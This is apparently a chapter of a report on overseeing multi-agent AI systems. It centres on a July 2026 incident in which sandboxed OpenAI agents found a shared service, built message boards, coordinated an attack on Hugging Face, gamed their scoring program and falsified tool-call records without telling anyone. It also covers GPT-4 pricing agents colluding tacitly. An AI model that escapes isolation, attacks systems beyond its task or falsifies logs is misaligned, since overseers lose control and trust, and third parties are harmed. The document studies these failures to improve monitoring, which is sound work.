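Agents may be able to coordinate without communicating directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents built on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents set prices over many rounds and could see earlier prices, but could not send one another messages. They soon charged more than the competitive price, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they held back from price cuts partly to avoid starting a price war.

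This case lies between convergence and collusion. The agents influence one another by responding to each other's prices, but there is no agreement for a monitor to find. Each seller's principal gets the higher profit it asked for, and the buyers bear the loss. If the insurer's repair costs rose in this way, whoever monitors the whole platform would have to compare quotes with costs to detect it. A simulated market with a few sellers and an older model can't show how common such pricing is in real markets.

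### How isolated agents found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended them to have no contact. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

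These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

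The sandboxes shared one internal service, Artifactory, which OpenAI let agents use to install software packages. Artifactory did not keep its users' activity separate, which made it a shared environment that nobody had planned. Agents that searched it for help with their tasks came across traces of other agents, and some began to leave messages there.

Most of the agents that did this were stuck. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

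The behaviour was not new in July. The table combines the two reports, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to Artifactory. |
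| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic puts Artifactory out of service. OpenAI replaces it, which wipes the messages, and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, including the main one. |
| 9 July | A coordinating agent joins and begins to assign work. |
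| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them. |
| 11 July | Agents obtain private data from a Hugging Face server before dawn, and run their own commands there by about 16:00. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, around 01:30, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Others continue. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
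| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems leads OpenAI to connect them with the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

By the end, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, taken production credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

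Wiping the messages in early July did not remove the tendency to write them. The research model had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks training rewarded some of this behaviour and made the idea of a message board more likely to recur.

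### A coordinator and a division of labour

The agent that started the main board was running out of budget for its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the second agent, sometimes through other agents.

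The agents divided the work into projects, many of which aimed to make an impossible task look solved. Some projects had owners. An agent could ask others to hold off on changing a shared file, or announce a plan and invite vetoes. These customs worked unevenly. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, received a veto on ethical grounds and did not send the email. Another announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

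Some projects depended on agents risking their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might end their runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but agreed after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

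When the attack on Hugging Face began to produce results, agents left other projects to join it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. The attack's main leaders, who did not include the coordinator described above, assigned newcomers to separate parts of the work.

### Did the group act like one agent?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* offers a strict test for whether the 700 agents can be described as a single attacker. A group counts as a collective agent to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational decision-maker with a goal. The prediction must also hold when someone changes the circumstances, so the test uses causal models, which represent what would happen under a change as well as what usually happens.

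An investigator could offer one repair firm's agent a job that would earn the firm $100 but cost the other firms $300 in lost work. A single seller that owned all the firms would decline the job, while a firm interested only in its own profit would accept. But an independent firm might also decline if it feared a price war, so the investigator would need a second case in which the others could not retaliate. In practice, the test needs a proposed goal, a model of the members acting separately for comparison, and a way to run the group repeatedly under different conditions.

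Nobody has run these experiments on the July agents. Some of the agents were ready to sacrifice their own tasks, which fits the idea of a collective agent, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the common work to others. But agents also overwrote one another's work, accidentally impersonated one another and ignored requests to wait. The coordinator also seems to have lost interest in the attack once its helpers found nothing useful for its own project. Running the experiments now would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it even to its own researchers. The insurer can monitor for unauthorised coordination without settling whether the group has a goal of its own, since the coordination does damage either way.

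### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The two reports give different motives for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their answers.

According to their explanation, the agents worked out within hours of setting up the board how to produce the answer that the scoring program expected for any task. From a paper about ExploitGym, they mistakenly concluded that the program would also read their records to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answer at once. Instead they spent days looking for a way to deceive the check they expected, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues.

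Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model identified information about the scoring program, or access to it, as a reason for 97 of them, and solutions or records of earlier attempts as a reason for 89. The scoring program was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent might want an earlier record either to learn about the scoring program or to find a solution. Still, agents that already had the expected answer had little need to steal it, which favours the investigators' account. If the agents were looking for the scoring program, locking away the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

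Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. A monitor that relies on one agent to report another would have received no reports.

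### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely sender for six more. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts record only a little over 90% of it, because some have gaps or end early. Agents also communicated in other places that the investigators did not fully capture.

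This was their third attempt. On the first two visits they worked with at most 285 transcripts, which covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. They did not learn that some records contained false entries until they received the larger set. Anyone who investigates a group of agents from a hand-picked sample of runs could miss something equally important.

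The three investigators could not read so much in six days, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents overlooked data, reported differences that did not exist and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an attacker had dishonestly described its malicious change to Hugging Face's code. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the accounts of the agents' goals.

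The transcripts are not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, at least 96, an agent had falsified part of the record of a tool call. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More skilful alterations would be harder to find, and the search missed at least one case the investigators knew about. OpenAI's technical report concludes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that the company's graders and monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a different log, but neither report establishes whether they do. Either way, the insurer has good reason to compare an agent's trace with records kept by the bank and the file store.

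OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's response, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They received no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credit. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators state that the text discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

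### Signs at the level of the group

The records contain several warning signs from before the attack. We can only infer whether these would have triggered an alarm, because nobody has published a test of group-level monitoring on these data.

The clearest sign was that runs meant to be isolated had any links at all. The interaction graph should have no arrows between such runs, so even one message that one agent writes and another reads is a violation. An alarm for this needs no estimate of normal traffic, and it would probably have gone off in May if OpenAI had recorded which run wrote and read each item. OpenAI may not have had those records, because many runs used the same Artifactory login until early July and the service's own log might not have distinguished them.

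Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Heavy traffic had already caused the outage on 4 July, which did raise an alert. An alert triggered by message volume would probably have worked too, but that depends on how much traffic ordinary software installation creates, which the reports don't give. In the part of Artifactory that held the main board, fewer than 5% of the non-message entries looked like legitimate use, which suggests that normal traffic there was comparatively small.

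One agent, the coordinator, sent about 10% of the assignments. That is 50 times the 0.2% that each agent would have sent if 500 had been active and had shared the work equally. The coordinator arrived on 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face, so an alarm triggered when one agent sends an unusually large share of assignments might have come in time. However, someone would first have had to recognise which messages were assignments, and stopping the coordinator might not have prevented the attack, which other agents led.

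Agents with different tasks were also working on the same side projects. By 10 July most messages concerned ways to deceive the scoring program. A monitor could have summarised each run in a sentence and counted how many runs had moved to the same activity outside their task. That count would have been grounds for suspicion but not proof of communication, because agents built on the same model and facing the same obstacle may converge without any contact. At least two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, and several found ways to falsify a record before one version spread.

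For the insurer, the first of these signs is the easiest to use. Ten copies of the assessment agent form 45 pairs. If the only permitted connection between them is the shared price guide, the insurer can list that connection and raise an alert for any other. It must also check whether agents are using the price guide to pass messages, for example by flagging entries that are not prices.

### What OpenAI missed and changed

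Before the attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, and the responders to the alert of 27 June found it again. After the outage in July, responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. People had the information but did not treat contact between isolated agents as a reason to stop, so a better detector would not have been enough.

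OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors had mainly covered staff's use of coding agents and were not running in these tests. This was probably the most serious omission, because the July agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the two companies connected that activity to the attack only when they compared the credentials each had found.

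OpenAI has since made or begun several changes:

- It is extending the monitoring of reasoning and actions to training and testing, with the goal of covering every model that can use tools.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and pages them at any hour for the most serious ones.
- Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity.
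- It is writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, and these include unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.
- It is restricting network access and isolating the services that sandboxes share.

OpenAI also paused some of its training, which "Raising and lowering autonomy as evidence comes in" covers.

The rule on unauthorised coordination directly addresses the group. Most of the other monitoring OpenAI describes checks for bad behaviour in individual runs or unusual network activity. That may be enough when agents write down what they are doing, as these did, but it would be less reliable if each agent in a group did something that looked harmless.

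OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. No outside check of this claim, or of OpenAI's replay of the attack, has been published. The claim is plausible because agents had reached the internet by 8 July and had discussed cheating for days. But a company that revises its monitoring after an incident knows what to look for, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

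### Competing readings of the incident

Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task. This makes it hard to defend early accounts that treated the attack as a side effect of agents doing their task. Fortune (2026) had reported a month earlier, on 29 July, that the models were looking for test answers and may not even have considered this cheating.

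After OpenAI's report appeared, attention turned to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identified gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's own conclusion that the models' alignment had failed as much as security had. These explanations are compatible, since better security could have kept the agents apart, a better response could have stopped them in June, and better training could have made them less willing to attack.

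The disagreement over how unusual the incident was is harder to settle. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Preliminary experiments give this some support. Giving the models the instructions and harness of OpenAI's Codex product cut their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. But improvised message boards had been appearing in OpenAI's training since May, and in AISI's tests later in July, agents also found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

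An attack on this scale may well be rare, but the conditions that made it possible are common. The insurer's agents also share services, run on the same model and sometimes receive tasks they can't complete, such as a claim with missing documents. Giving them an approved way to report an impossible task would remove one reason to look for help elsewhere.

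## Finding the cause of a failure and stopping the agents

After an alert, the insurer has to stop the harm quickly and find out what caused it, but stopping the agents carelessly can destroy the evidence. When OpenAI replaced its overloaded package service in July, for example, it also wiped the messages that its agents had left there.

The insurer should therefore begin by copying the traces, the shared files and the agents' memories to a place where no agent can change them. Next it should put the events in order. Tracing which earlier records each action used is safer than relying on times alone, because clocks on different systems may differ by a few seconds. It should then look for the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. For the customer who received $1,000 instead of $1,500, that was Assessment 2's edit to the price guide. Finally, the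 insurer should identify the person accountable for the failure.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, so that a mistake is not yet decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. If the insurer had an agent to confirm every new limit against several quotes, the decisive step under this definition would be that agent's failure to catch the mistake. The first definition suggests restricting who may edit the guide, while this one suggests improving the check, and the insurer may well need to do both.

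### Why the cause can be hard to find

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may not find the cause of a failure: its record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to recognise, or no decisive step exists.

The insurer's record would be incomplete if the file store had not recorded which version of the price guide Assessment 7 read. Who&When, a widely used research collection of 184 failed runs, has a similar gap because it contains what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of these failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause. In their own collection of 220 failures, a model that could search the full record identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

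Even a complete record may leave it unclear which step caused a failure. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle. The intake agent's summary of the police report left out the time of the theft, and the assessment agent did not open the report itself. An investigator who expects summaries to include every time and date will blame the intake agent, while one who expects assessors to read the original will blame the assessment agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 runs disagreed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. They had the whole trace, which suggests that the better record-keeping Reid and colleagues call for would not fully resolve the difficulty.

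Sometimes a failure has no decisive step. After a flood, an insurer's ten assessment agents might each ask the same repair firm for an urgent visit. Every request is reasonable, but together they fill the firm's calendar, and a family without heating waits three weeks. Cancelling any one request would have made almost no difference. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and conclude that only the whole set of agents can be identified as the cause. To fix the problem, the insurer would have to change how its agents share the firm's time.

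### How often models name the right agent and step

Reading long traces is slow for people, so researchers have tried to automate it. Who&When (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of having a language model identify the agent and the step. The model either read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first decisive error, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step.

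Scores published in 2026 are higher, but most come from different tasks. Chen and colleagues used natural failures, as Who&When does, but supplied complete records and let the model rerun the system to test possible causes. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead contains 12,326 failures produced by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. It includes only errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so the decisive step is known without anyone having to judge it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games.

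| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results | Natural, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Natural, full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xu and Gao, GPT-4.1 | Inserted | – | 58.8% |
| Xu and Gao, models trained on the benchmark's labels | Inserted | – | 99.7–100% |

The near-perfect scores are misleading. In these games, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so anyone could find the error by picking the last step with reasoning. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Scores for models without this training fell by at most 9 points.

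Inserted errors can also be easier to spot from their wording. On another benchmark, a simple program that read one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. A crude guess can score well even on a benchmark without inserted errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right in 88% and 96% of failures on two sets of customer-service runs.

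*AgenTracer* (2026) does use the original Who&When. It reports that a small model trained for the purpose beat large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%. Chen and colleagues' results are probably the best guide for the insurer, because its failures are natural and it has full records. In the table, their method was also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy fell to 60.6% for the agent and 27.6% for the step. At that level, a model can suggest where an investigator should look first, but the insurer shouldn't blame anyone based on its output alone.

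### Replaying a run with one step changed

The insurer can test a suspected cause by *counterfactual replay*. It restores everything to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the agents continue. For the underpaid claim, it could give Assessment 7 the previous version of the price guide, which had the $900 limit, and see whether Assessment 7 now recommends $1,500.

One replay is not enough, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose a wrongly refused claim would come out right in 30% of replays even if nobody changed anything. A useless correction would then appear to work 30% of the time if the insurer replayed it once, but it would succeed in five replays out of five only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). The insurer should also replay the original step several times, so that it can calculate

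effect of the correction = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original step

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this measure in a simulated back office for an online shop, with five replays of each kind. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each model to replace one action. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The comparison with the original step was essential because restarting from a random step without changing anything succeeded 27.7% of the time.

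In one of these runs, an agent issued refunds for late deliveries but failed to send the customer a complete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five replays succeeded, compared with one of five for the original email, an effect of 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of its replays succeeded, compared with three of five without the change, an effect of −60 percentage points.

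Five replays of each kind still give only a rough estimate. If the true success rates were 80% and 30%, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points. With 32 of each, it would be about 11.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used far more replays in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the decline in that chance. In the other 30, the decline was more gradual, so a failure often has no single decisive step even when one agent works alone.

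These measurements also bear on the argument by In and colleagues that models seem bad at finding causes mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they asked models several times, the different answers matched different experts' views. But models still did badly when Shen and colleagues compared their answers with measured chances of success. At 64 of the 95 blamed steps that the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. The insurer should therefore be wary of asking a model where a run went wrong, since it may name a step even if nothing went wrong.

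Replay has its own limits. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts per failure, including some used only to test the models' answers, and could exactly reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. More replays don't fix a bad reconstruction because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, averaging reduces random variation but generally can't remove a systematic error. If the insurer restored a claim but left today's price guide in place, every replay would use the wrong limit. The insurer must also run the replays in a sealed copy of its systems, or it might pay the same customer five times.

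### Who answers for the failure

Finding the decisive step does not settle who is answerable for it. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an agent, so the agent can't be answerable. They recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for a system, an approval or a control, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor after a failure.

The insurer's register links Assessment 2 to a named owner, who should explain why the agent relied on a single quote. The owner of the price guide should also answer for letting any assessment agent change it without review. Blaming the clerk, who saw only the recommendation, would leave the weakness in place. The insurer can hold the manager of repair bookings responsible for the flood of requests, even though no single request caused the delay.

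### What each response can and can't undo

The insurer can't wait for the investigation to finish before it acts. Its options, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Response | Example | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | The harness holds a payment until a clerk decides | Anything the agent did before the hold |
| Pause a run | The harness suspends Assessment 7 in the middle of a claim | Messages it has sent and edits that others have read |
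| Withdraw a permission | Assessment agents can no longer edit the price guide | Edits they have already made |
| Undo changes | The file store restores the previous guide | Payments based on the $400 limit, and copies of the limit in agents' memories |
| Stop an agent and everything it started | The harness ends Assessment 7 and its helpers | Completed actions, and work it passed to agents it did not start |
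| Halt the whole group | Staff process claims by hand | Earlier harm, delays to unrelated claims, and anything outside agents do |

A pause is often the best first response to an uncertain alert, as with OpenAI's monitor for long sessions. But pausing Assessment 7 would not protect other customers while the $400 limit remained in the guide, so the insurer would also need to restore the guide.

Withdrawing a permission works only if the change reaches agents already running, so Reid and colleagues advise interrupting agents whose permissions change mid-task.

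Changes are easiest to undo before they leave the insurer's systems. If the payment agent queued payments until the end of the day, staff could cancel a wrong one, whereas money that has reached a customer's account may be hard to recover. Reid and colleagues recommend such cancellation windows, along with saved checkpoints that an organisation can return to. But if the insurer restored everything to the previous evening's checkpoint, it could lose correct work on hundreds of claims. It would do better to use the interaction graph to find and reopen only the claims that relied on the bad limit.

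The insurer is justified in halting the group when it can't tell which agents are affected or when the harm is spreading faster than staff can trace it. Someone on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a meeting. Before restarting the agents, the insurer should clear false entries from shared files and memories.

### Agents that keep running after their parent stops

Some agents can start other agents, known as *sub-agents*, to do part of a job. Each sub-agent has its own loop and task, so ending the parent's loop doesn't automatically end the sub-agent's. Suppose Assessment 7 starts four sub-agents to read a long claim, and each of them starts four more. If the insurer stops only Assessment 7, 20 agents keep running, and nobody may know about them. Reid and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with these orphaned sub-agents.

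With *inherited shutdown*, stopping a parent also stops every agent below it. Reid and colleagues describe a parent that signals its own sub-agents to stop. But if a parent has four sub-agents and each of those has four more, a sub-agent that has crashed can't pass the signal to the four below it. It is safer for the harness to keep a list of which agent started which and stop all 21 itself.

A time limit stops agents that the shutdown missed. If every sub-agent expires after 30 minutes, an orphaned one can't run for days. But it could still do damage in those 30 minutes, and it might start a new sub-agent just before it expires. Each new sub-agent should therefore inherit its parent's deadline instead of getting another 30 minutes.

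A population limit restricts how many sub-agents can run at once. If the insurer allowed Assessment 7 no more than nine, including those started by its sub-agents, stopping it could leave at most nine orphans instead of 20. This can reduce the damage, but it doesn't stop the orphans. Reid and colleagues also suggest limiting computing resources and how often agents may call other services.

In an emergency, the insurer should first withdraw the agents' permission to start new agents, because otherwise more could appear while it is stopping the existing ones. It can then stop everything on the harness's list and check the bank's and file store's own records for any further activity under those agents' identifiers.

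## How much human reviewers can check

The insurer could respond to most of these failures by having a person approve what the agents do. But an approval doesn't show that the person checked the work. The clerk who approved the $1,000 payment, for example, never saw the price guide that caused the error.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can outpace people's ability to intervene. *Oversight saturation* occurs when agents produce more than the people responsible can meaningfully check. It is easy to overlook because people can process almost any number of requests without reading them.

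### Trusting the system too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. A clerk might approve a wrong payment because an agent recommended it, or overlook a suspicious claim because no monitor flagged it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a strong experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

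| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap arose because good suggestions helped them, rather than because bad ones misled them. The researchers invented the AI product and its error rate, so these figures don't predict how often people follow bad advice from a real system.

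Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer each question alone before seeing a real system's answer and its sources. This showed both when the system helped and when it did harm. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the system wrong, physicians abandoned their right answer 17 times. Fifteen of those were among the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the system's answer, and only two were among the other 25. The insurer should therefore not assume that attaching documents to a recommendation makes the clerk's approval safer, because a document that seems to support a wrong recommendation may make it more persuasive.

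*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a system if they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still showed the bias, so deciding first does not remove it.

Other studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That rate is not comparable with 17 out of 48, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make experts switch to a wrong answer more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did.

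Training does not seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those with an error-free version. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

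Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge claims, since a clerk who spends two years approving recommendations gets little practice at assessing them. The evidence for this is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern about trainee doctors, but draws mostly on opinion papers and surveys. As a precaution, it would be sensible for each clerk to assess a few claims a week from scratch, and the insurer could compare the results with the agents' recommendations.

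### Tiring of repeated requests

The best recent evidence on human approval of agents' actions comes from a company's study of its own product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment and approved or refused the commands Claude Code proposed. Partway through each session, the tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one of these requests, though the software would not run it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

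The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace manual approval. But even if people caught three times as many such commands on their own systems, they would miss more than half.

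People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where the requests described each action in plain language and were far fewer than in a long coding session. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the plain language or the smaller number of requests helped.

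*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. An insurer therefore encourages approvals if its clerks can approve a payment with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it.

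### How many reviewers the insurer needs

If each review takes three minutes, a person who reviews for six hours a day can check 360 ÷ 3 = 120 items. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the invoice and the policy, the number falls to 18.

| What people review | Items a day | Reviewers at 3 minutes | Reviewers at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20,000 | 167 | 1,112 |
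| Every claim | 1,000 | 9 | 56 |
| Alerts about single actions | 202 | 2 | 12 |
| Alerts about whole runs | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The alert counts come from the example in "Monitoring a single agent: separate actions and whole runs". Approving every action is clearly impractical. Two people could handle the 202 alerts a day if three minutes is enough for each, but they would have little spare capacity. If a storm raised the number of alerts by half, to 303 a day, they would fall behind by 63 a day, and after a working week their backlog would be more than a full day's work.

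Reviewers can also be ineffective even when there are enough of them. Only 1.8 of the 202 alerts are true, so each reviewer sees about one real problem a day among a hundred false alarms. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those, the monitor and reviewers together stop 72% of all harmful actions. If the reviewers recognise only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the total falls to 12%.

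### When one company doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

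| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also grew, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

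The study can't establish that review became worse, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and a comment may be trivial. The company also chose to send some changes through automated approval. Reviewers weren't simply approving AI-written changes without checking them. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

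The study also doesn't show that quality held up. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Nobody measured what share of faults reviewers caught before and after the change. The study covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

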